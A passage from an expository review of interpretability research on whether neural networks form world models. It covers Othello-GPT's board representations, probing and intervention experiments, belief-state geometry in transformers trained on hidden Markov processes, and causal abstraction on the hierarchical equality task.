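In a forum post about the work, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but a commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for it. When Cao and colleagues tried the method on matrices from two larger models, the language model that judged the pieces did little or no better than chance at finding the odd one out. This suggests the claim was premature.

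The size of the largest network decomposed so far depends on what the pieces are required to do. In mid-2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) still described the four-layer model as the largest with a full decomposition. Cao and colleagues have since decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019, into 442,368 pieces. Their standard is less strict, because the pieces have to reproduce each matrix's outputs on typical activations, but the decomposition need not hold up when pieces are removed in every combination. They decomposed only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a far larger model.

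Vigouroux and Sharkey took the opposite approach and decomposed only what the model uses on a chosen set of inputs, leaving everything else in one undivided remainder. In a twelve-layer model with 85 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), they looked for the pieces behind two Python conventions, abbreviating the library "numpy" to "np" and "pandas" to "pd", and found 248. They then swapped the output directions of two matching pairs without changing the input directions. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. Because the edit changed the rule itself, it affected the two phrases wherever they occurred, whereas changing an activation affects only one input.

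These methods have not yet produced a unique list of parts. When researchers decomposed the four-layer model twice, using the same weights but different random starts, the best matches between the two sets of parts had an average similarity of about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that two parts point the same way. Targeted decompositions of the same model agreed much better, but they covered only two short phrases.

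## Othello: whether a network trained on lists of moves represents the board

In modular addition the state is also the answer, so a network that gets every sum right must hold the state at least at its output. In a board game, the state and the answer are different. A list of Othello moves gives only the squares played, but anyone who wants to know which moves are legal next has to work out where the black and white discs are. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on such lists and then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

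### The game and the network

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can affect discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

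The legal continuations depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so the board is the natural state. The state map computes the board by playing through the list of moves.

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where a player can place a disc. The tokens are only labels, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, that there are two players, or that discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the first copy, 5.17% for the second, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

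Memorising games can't explain the network's low error rate. Every game opens with one of four moves. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. They point out that other openings can lead to some of the same boards, but the network receives only lists of moves.

### Looking for black and white

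Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20.4% of squares at every layer of the copy trained on random games. The best linear probe on an untrained network misclassified 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little.

The linear probes' error rate suggests that they could recognise empty squares but did little better than guess the colour of the discs on the others. On average, about 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time, which is close to the linear probes' result. Recognising an empty square is easier than identifying a disc's colour, because a square stays occupied once its token appears in the list.

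Li and colleagues next tried non-linear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The lowest error fell to 1.7% for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games, but stayed at 25.4% for an untrained network.

Melanie Mitchell, in her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls that this result did not impress her. The activations might contain only a compressed copy of the move list, and a probe with a hidden layer, trained directly on boards, might have learned to compute the board from that copy. The untrained network provides some evidence against this explanation, because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got one square in four wrong. But a trained network might compress the list in a form that is easier to decode, so this control doesn't rule out her explanation.

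Interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues took a partial game, picked one disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite colour. They had to repeat the adjustment over five successive layers, because the next layer tended to undo an edit made in only one. They then took the network's top predictions, as many as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have produced the altered board, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. No training game led to any of those boards, so there would be no reason to expect this result if the network had only memorised continuations.

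They also changed each square in turn and recorded the effect on the probability of one chosen move. In the copy trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the copy trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves good players prefer.

### Mine and yours

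In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the disc labels used to probe the copy trained on random games. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

The square E4 shows why the labels matter so much. In a game that begins E3, D3, C5, F5, C3, the disc on E4 starts white. Black's E3 turns it black, White's F5 turns it white again, and the other moves don't change it.

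| After the move | Next to move | Colour of E4 | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 (Black) | White | black | yours |
| D3 (White) | Black | black | mine |
| C5 (Black) | White | black | yours |
| F5 (White) | Black | white | yours |
| C3 (Black) | White | white | mine |

Between E3 and D3 nothing happens to the disc, but its relative label switches because the turn passes. Suppose the activations contain a number $s$, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number $t$, which is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe for the colour black computes $us + vt + c$, with $u$, $v$ and $c$ fixed in advance, and answers "black" if the result is positive. After E3 both $s$ and $t$ are −1, and after D3 both are 1. The disc is black each time, so both results must be positive, and so must their sum:

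$$(-u - v + c) + (u + v + c) = 2c$$

After F5 and C3 the disc is white, so neither result may be positive:

$$(-u + v + c) + (u - v + c) = 2c$$

No linear probe can work on these two numbers, because the same number would have to be both positive and not positive. A probe with a hidden layer can, because two ReLU units can produce the absolute value $|s + t|$, which is 2 when the disc is black and 0 when it is white. The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues most likely did something similar. If so, Mitchell was right that a probe computed part of the answer, but that part was the trivial step of combining the relative label with whose turn it was.

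Others have repeated the comparison. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and got nearly the same figures. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and reported near-perfect edits with them. The table gives the share of squares that each probe got right at its best layer, with error rates converted to accuracy where necessary.

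| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | – |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | – | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Linear, untrained network | 73.3% | 37.0% | – |
| Non-linear, untrained network | 74.6% | – | – |

The two figures for linear probes on an untrained network can't measure the same thing. Always answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time by Li and colleagues' count, so an accuracy of 37% is worse than answering without using the network. Training the network raises accuracy well above either figure.

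Nanda and colleagues also found a much simpler way to edit the network's representation of the board, which was to add the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 with no edit. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older gradient method. The success of linear probes made Mitchell rethink her position. She and some collaborators then tried to disprove the result and failed, which impressed her further.

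### What the change of labels says about comparison

The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. With the same network, game and class of probe, the comparison failed with one set of labels and succeeded with the other. The claim that no linear probe can recover the state is therefore about both the network and the way the state is written down. From the first experiment alone, a researcher would have concluded, as Li and colleagues did, that the network's representation of the board was non-linear in some essential way.

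Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Their example is a hypothetical neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. One could call it a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of the squared distance used in Newton's law of gravity. In Othello, labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" is more useful than labelling them by colour, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

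Some evidence for the relative labels doesn't depend on fitting a probe. Hazineh and colleagues looked at which earlier moves each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer, drew on. In the third and fourth layers, nearly every head drew either on the moves of the player about to move or on those of the opponent. Because the player about to move changes each turn, these heads alternated between odd and even positions in the list instead of consistently following black or white.

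Late in the network, there seems to be no second linear copy of the board beyond the one a probe finds. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe at a late layer that was right 99.4% of the time. They then deleted the two directions it used for each square from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three labels.

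A sparse autoencoder lets a researcher look for features without choosing labels first. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, applied the method to their own Othello network and found features for corners and edges in the first layer. In the second to fourth layers they found features that seemed to mark discs that can no longer be flipped, though these varied between runs with different random starts. In a 2024 report cited by Singh and colleagues, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board features. Someone relying on this tool, without the labels "mine" and "yours" to look for, could easily have missed a board that a linear probe recovers almost perfectly.

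### From the moves to the board

A person would work out the board by playing through the moves one at a time. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. The layer that completes the board after move 21 can read only what earlier layers produced for move 20, and those layers hadn't yet completed the board for that move. Like the transformers that composed rearrangements, the network has to reach the current state without passing through all the earlier ones.

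Nanda and colleagues used the weights to trace how the network represents empty squares, which are those not yet played. They multiplied the vector for each move's token by the matrices of the first attention layer to find what that layer adds to the residual stream at later positions once the move has been played. The resulting vector points almost directly away from the probe's direction for "empty" on the same square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. After the first attention layer, a probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

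Colour takes more layers to decode accurately. After the first full layer, a linear probe with the relative labels gets 90.9% of squares right, or about six errors per board. By the seventh layer, it makes about one error in every four boards. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could also read which discs the latest move had flipped, which helps to explain the improvement. Subtracting the direction for a flipped disc shifted the predicted moves towards those for the board without that flip. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but a weaker one than editing the board directly.

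In 2024 a group of student researchers looked at single neurons to see how the network fills in the colours. Mitchell's essay describes two of the rules they found:

- If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".
- If the token for B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list, then B4 is empty.

The rule about A4 is a reasonable guess. The disc on A4 has probably trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, so all four now belong to the player who just moved, the opponent of the player about to move. But the rule doesn't check who owned those discs or whether there is anything on D4. If the move was legal because of a column or a diagonal instead, the rule can mark the row wrongly, and other neurons have to outweigh it. The students conjectured that the network combines many such local rules, none fully reliable, and has no single compact procedure for updating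 the board. They called this a bag of heuristics.

The conjecture fits the gradual improvement from layer to layer, but a few clear examples don't rule out a more systematic mechanism. Singh and colleagues, two of whom had been in the student group, mention later work by Jim Maar, who in 2025 described circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. They say these circuits are not local rules.

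### From the board to the next move

Rules are easier to find in the second half of the computation. Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron in the layers between attention layers. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions, which could be about the status of any square, the last move, or the discs that move flipped. A path through the tree is a rule. For instance, a neuron might be active when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is the current player's, which makes a move on the empty square legal.

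In the sixth layer (layer 5 in Singh and colleagues' numbering), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The network's predictions stayed accurate when they replaced such neurons with the trees' outputs, but performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons, most of all in the sixth and seventh layers.

Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test of whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each of the 60 squares, they chose two lines of discs that would make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to one of them. They then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with control positions where only the other line did. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 in the first set and 0.031 in the controls. On the 48 squares outside the central four by four, it fell below a tenth of its original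 value in 34% of the first set and 8% of the controls. The neurons therefore have roughly the specific roles their trees describe, but in most positions the move kept a good part of its probability without them, and Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must be contributing.

The network may have one way of predicting legal moves that bypasses its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a probe got all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. From about the thirtieth move on, the predictions were sometimes legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe got the whole board right, and this happened more often towards the end of the game. The trend was the same when they required the probe to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that make each move legal.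 Late in a game few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. But editing the board representation in these late positions still changed the predictions as it should, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit, so the network seems to use the board as well.

A network may not use the board even when a probe can read it. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks as small as one layer with a single attention head, which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board in their one-layer networks, but editing that representation didn't change the predictions as expected. A four-layer network with one head behaved like the full eight-layer network. Even in the eight-layer network, edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probe is most accurate there. The network has apparently already used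 the board by that point.

### Seven other architectures

Nearly all of this work concerns one architecture, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models (GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same two sets of games. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, they failed between 2.8% and 6.2% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary language didn't help much and often made the results worse.

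Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' activations directly rather than probing them for the board. They took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, fitted a linear map from one set to the other, and measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the second model's vectors in direction. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing results.

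A high similarity shows only that two models arrange positions in similar ways. All the models trained on the same lists, so they could agree because they had picked up the same statistics about moves. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so they didn't share an accurate account of the legal moves. More relevant evidence comes from the examples Yuan and Søgaard plot, where the token closest to a predicted move is the one for a neighbouring square. This suggests that the models recover some of the board's layout. The retest gives good evidence that other architectures learn to predict legal moves, and much weaker evidence that they represent who owns each disc.

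### Whether this is a world model

There is good evidence that the original network represents the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025 that a simple function should be able to read the state from the activations but not from the input, that the state shouldn't be inferable from the output, and that it should influence the output. The colours of the discs fit all three conditions well. They are not in general a linear function of the moves, and a disc can often change colour without affecting which moves are legal. Editing the network's representation of the colours changes its predictions in the right way, even on boards that no game can reach.

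Mitchell accepts that the network encodes the board and uses this encoding, but doubts that it should be called a "model". She thinks a world model should be abstract and efficient to use, like an orrery, a mechanical model that shows where the planets will be. She argues that if the students are right, Othello-GPT is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles, in that it relies on many corrections, gives mostly accurate answers, and would not transfer to a ten-by-ten board.

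This contrast is less sharp than it sounds for the step from board to moves, because a collection of local rules can be an algorithm if it is complete and each rule is correct. On an eight-by-eight board, exactly 960 lines of discs can make a move legal, an average of 16 per playable square. A program that checks all 960 states the rule completely and correctly. If the checks ran in parallel, the program would look like a mass of unrelated local checks, which is close to what Singh and colleagues found.

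The objection has more force against the step from moves to board, where the individual rules are wrong some of the time and the answer depends on their errors cancelling. Nothing guarantees that they will cancel in an unusual game. Under the definition that Vafa and colleagues use, it doesn't matter how the network arrives at the board as long as it arrives at the right one. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know when the network will arrive at the wrong one. (Two tests of Othello networks that look at outputs and at adaptation to new tasks come up with the taxi routes and the planetary orbits.)

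Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares of a ten-by-ten board, so researchers cannot test Mitchell's question about such a board on it directly. The closest question they can test is whether the network applies one rule everywhere or keeps a separate copy for each part of the board. The neurons that researchers have been able to describe are tied to particular squares, which suggests separate copies. This may have as much to do with the input as with the network's ability to abstract, because Othello-GPT started from 60 unrelated symbols, without the knowledge that the squares form a grid, which a programmer uses to write one loop over the whole board.

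## Hidden Markov processes: when the state to look for is a probability distribution

The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board exactly. In many other processes, the observations leave the state uncertain. The standard description of such a process is a hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states. At each step, the model emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

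Comparing a network with a hidden Markov process requires a state map that gives one answer for each input. But the same tokens can come from different hidden states, so the hidden state is generally not a function of the input. The tokens do determine the probability of each hidden state. Researchers call this list of probabilities the belief state, though the term implies nothing about minds.

### From hidden states to belief states

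*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden states are S0 (about to emit the 0), S1 (about to emit the 1) and SR (about to emit the random bit).

Write the belief as a row $\eta$ with one probability for each hidden state. For each token $x$ there is a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

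$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the old belief gave to $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

Suppose an observer who starts with no idea which state the process is in sees a 1. The process can't have been in S0. If it was in S1, which contributes a probability of 1/3, it is now in SR. If it was in SR, which emits a 1 half the time and so contributes 1/6, it is now in S0. Dividing both probabilities by their total of 1/2 gives the second row of this table.

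| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After seeing 1, 0, the observer predicts the next token just as it did at the start, but its belief about the hidden state is different. This changes its prediction one token later. If the next token is 0, the one after it must be 1, whereas after a 0 at the start, a 1 is only two-thirds likely. The process has three hidden states and seven belief states, and the observer is certain of the hidden state in three of them.

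A predictor that works one token at a time must therefore still distinguish between beliefs even when they agree about the next token. It is a theorem that a recurrent network, which carries forward only its current vector, can predict optimally only if that vector contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future. Shai and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for transformers, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens.

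### A fractal in the residual stream

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the three states, is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after A, about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01) after AA, and about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) after AB. The observer never becomes certain, and longer sequences keep producing new beliefs.

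Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with one corner for each hidden state. Seeing an A maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle towards the A corner, and seeing a B or a C does the same towards its own corner. Applying these three maps repeatedly in every possible order produces a fractal, so the theory predicts this shape before anyone looks inside a network.

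Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next token. They ran it on all possible sequences up to its limit of ten tokens and recorded the vector $a$ in the final residual stream. They then used linear regression to fit $Wa + c$ to the correct belief. The resulting points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

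A regression on 64 numbers might produce the shape by itself, so they ran several checks. Early in training, the same procedure gave only a blur, and the fractal sharpened as the network's predictions improved. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the sequences, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

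Mess3 is a weak test case because no linear probe can tell its beliefs from its next-token probabilities. The two are linearly equivalent, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. With these numbers, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the matching state. A network that represented only next-token probabilities would therefore also contain the fractal.

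### A state spread over several layers

The Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR) avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who knows that a new group of three is about to begin gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. An observer who has just seen the first bit of a group does too, but has to remember that bit to predict the third. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token.

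Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the final one. When they joined the vectors from all the layers into one vector, the regression recovered the beliefs well. They also measured the distance between every pair of belief states as represented in the network. These distances followed the true distances between beliefs closely ($R^2$ = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31).

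The comparison favours beliefs somewhat, because the regression that produced the represented points was fitted to beliefs. It also had several times as many inputs as in the single-layer tests. The result still shows that the network retains distinctions that its next prediction doesn't need, which the Mess3 result could not show.

It makes sense that the geometry is lost by the final layer, which only has to produce the next-token probabilities. The network can drop other distinctions before then. Attention layers at later positions read from earlier layers, where parts of the belief may still be available. A researcher who probed one layer at a time would have wrongly concluded that the network did not distinguish these states.

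A probe can also give misleading results if it is trained to predict the generator's hidden state rather than the probability distribution over those states. After the tokens 1, 0, the Zero-One-Random process is equally likely to be in S0 or S1. Even on a perfect predictor, a probe trained to name the hidden state would be wrong half the time here, and its low score would look like evidence that the network has no world model. Othello researchers didn't have to choose between these targets, because the correct belief about an Othello board is always certain.

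Shai and colleagues acknowledge that their processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and that they knew each process in advance. For a realistic board game, a full list of state probabilities would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so any representation of it would have to be compressed. They did not intervene on the activations or test whether the network updates beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts RRXOR perfectly although its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. Good prediction alone therefore doesn't guarantee the linear geometry, though training tends to produce it.

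### Which description of the process?

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same token statistics, so "the belief over hidden states" depends on which model one picks. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs over the hidden states of the smallest model. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested this in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, using processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate.

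One of these, the Bloch Walk, has four tokens. A single quantum bit of memory is enough to generate it, while an ordinary generator would need infinitely many hidden states. Its beliefs lie in a disc, and every point on the edge is a state of certainty, whereas a triangle of beliefs over three hidden states has only three such points, at its corners. Another, the Moon process, has no finite generator of either kind, but a three-dimensional vector updated by matrices still describes it. These vectors are not lists of probabilities over hidden states, though each one still determines the probability of every possible future. "Quantum" refers here to the geometry, which a network can reproduce with ordinary numbers on an ordinary computer.

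Both transformers and recurrent networks developed the predicted shapes. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between the corresponding points recovered from the network, and found $R^2$ values between 0.99 and 1.00. For a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens, the values were at most 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process. This rules out only that one alternative, and the evidence again comes from regression, with no intervention on the networks.

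Networks depart from the ideal geometry when a lower-dimensional description exists. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into one token from a vocabulary of 432. A joint belief over all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations.

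They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so the five beliefs become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. At high noise levels they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy, but at low levels they kept the separate beliefs throughout training. So for at least part of training, the state description that best fits the network is simpler than the data requires.

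The state that a comparison should look for also depends on what the observer can see, even when the underlying processes are the same. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of processes that respond to each other's output. An observer who sees both outputs can track each process separately, and in one experiment the beliefs took up 8 dimensions. When either output was hidden, the observer had to track the two processes jointly, in about 22 dimensions. Networks trained on the two kinds of data followed the same trend, needing on average 16 and 27 dimensions to account for 95% of their variation.

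### Reaching the belief without updating it

Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one, token by token, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 does instead.

They found two different fractals. The one after the last step matched the beliefs, but the one between the attention layer and the feed-forward layer did not. It matched a simpler formula, in which each earlier token makes its own correction to the starting belief $\pi$, regardless of the other tokens:

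$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other hidden states, a token's correction is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ for each step further back the token is. The attention weights shrank at the same rate.

In one version of the process, $x$ was 0.15 and each state emitted its own letter 60% of the time. A single A raises the probability of the matching state from 0.33 to 0.60. Summing the effects of a long run of A's would give 0.93, but the correct belief levels off at 0.82 because evidence counts for less when the observer already expects it. The feed-forward layer bends the shape formed by the sums into the shape formed by the correct beliefs.

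Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted when this mechanism would fail. When $x$ is greater than 1/3, the factor $1 - 3x$ is negative, so a token's influence changes sign with every step, but attention weights cannot be negative. As predicted, a network with one attention head formed an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions. Adding a second head fixed both problems. The formula matched the intermediate shape well when states emitted their own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, and less well outside that range.

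In a one-layer network, the finished belief appears only after the feed-forward layer, where later positions cannot access it. The network therefore recomputes the belief from the tokens at each position and never applies the update rule, much like the transformers that composed rearrangements without tracking each swap.

A similar averaging step produces a map in Brenner, Knösche and Scherf's *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). Their walkers move up, down, left or right on a grid and must reach a set endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The position and the number of steps taken determine the probabilities of all future moves. In small transformers, the activations after the first attention layer encoded the two coordinates, each divided by the number of steps taken, and the logarithm of that number. The attention head averaged the vectors for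 the earlier moves, and opposite moves had vectors pointing in opposite directions.

A successful probe would not be surprising, because position on a grid, like the counter's position on a line, is easy to compute from the moves. Brenner and colleagues therefore also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the three quantities. These quantities explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations, so the activations at that stage contain little else.

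In one variant they placed obstacles so that three positions, (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), allowed the same next moves with the same probabilities but had different futures. (The test described with the planetary orbits also deals with networks that merge states with the same legal next moves.) The activations after attention still separated the three positions. Later layers turned this common map into each variant's next-move probabilities, and in those layers the similarity between networks trained on different variants fell sharply.

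Recurrent networks matched the transformers' accuracy on the same walks. Linear probes could also recover position and time from the recurrent networks, but these networks mixed that information with other information and had no separate stage devoted to the map. Both kinds of network have to track the same state, so the clean map in the transformers comes from their architecture.

### Testing whether networks use the beliefs

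More recent experiments include the interventions the original study lacked. Ehrlich and colleagues took a network trained on two interacting processes and replaced its belief about one of them with the belief from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief, and mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. This is strong evidence that the network uses its beliefs about the two processes separately. This kind of editing did not work well for some other processes they tried.

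Balcells and colleagues moved to pretrained language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They chose 40 hidden Markov models whose output the language models predicted well, and prompted six of the language models with 20,000 letters from each. The best linear probes recovered the beliefs with $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing the appropriate belief into the activations left the predictions about as good as before, but writing in an unrelated one made them much worse.

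Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Decoders trained on the models' intermediate layers usually predicted better than the models themselves, so the models seem to use only part of the information in their activations.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account that centers on dependence on recent tokens. They trained a one-layer transformer on a single process with three hidden states and found that its attention fell mostly on the last few tokens. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. When earlier tokens quickly lose their influence on a process, a short window of recent tokens nearly determines the belief, so a belief probe could succeed on a network that keeps only such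 a window. The two accounts may be closer than they seem, since the sum that Piotrowski and colleagues found after attention is also a weighted list of recent tokens. In pre-trained models, Dai and colleagues found no single algorithm that explained the predictions across all processes. They also found information in early layers that later computation bypassed.

Controls matter even more when the data resemble ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden process with eight states steered the text that one language model wrote, and a second model was trained on that text. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs from the second model's activations. A control model without this training guessed the current state better than chance, but its activations fit the beliefs poorly. Another control was trained on text that covered all eight states equally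 but didn't show the rules for moving between them. Its $R^2$ was only about 0.08 lower than the fully trained model's, because after enough text from one state the belief is close to certain, so recognising the state is enough to approximate it. Only this 0.08 difference is evidence that the fully trained model had learned how the hidden state changes.

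## The equality task: why a flexible translation can match any algorithm to any network

As with the addition networks, finding a state inside a network does not show which algorithm the network uses. Researchers have studied this stricter question closely using the hierarchical equality task. Given four objects *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the solver must say whether (*a* = *b*) has the same truth value as (*c* = *d*). The answer is false for (1, 1, 2, 3), because only the first pair matches, and true for (4, 5, 6, 7), because neither pair matches.

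Psychologists use versions of this puzzle to test abstract reasoning in young children and animals. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that some researchers thought neural networks could not learn to solve such puzzles for new objects, but that later experiments showed they can. The natural algorithm compares each pair and then compares the two results. Another algorithm keeps a copy of *a* and does all the comparing in the last step. Both give the same answers, so outputs alone can't show which one a network follows.

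### Borrowing a comparison from another input

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed system implements a simpler algorithm. The two must agree when they run normally and also when someone interferes with them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, require a network $\mathcal{L}$ and an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ to satisfy

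$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$, where $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the input and the change and then running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Constructive causal abstraction, a stricter version, assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

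The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching, as in the example of the French and German capitals, with an algorithm to predict the result. It copies the activations that supposedly hold one variable from the run on a source input into the run on a base input.

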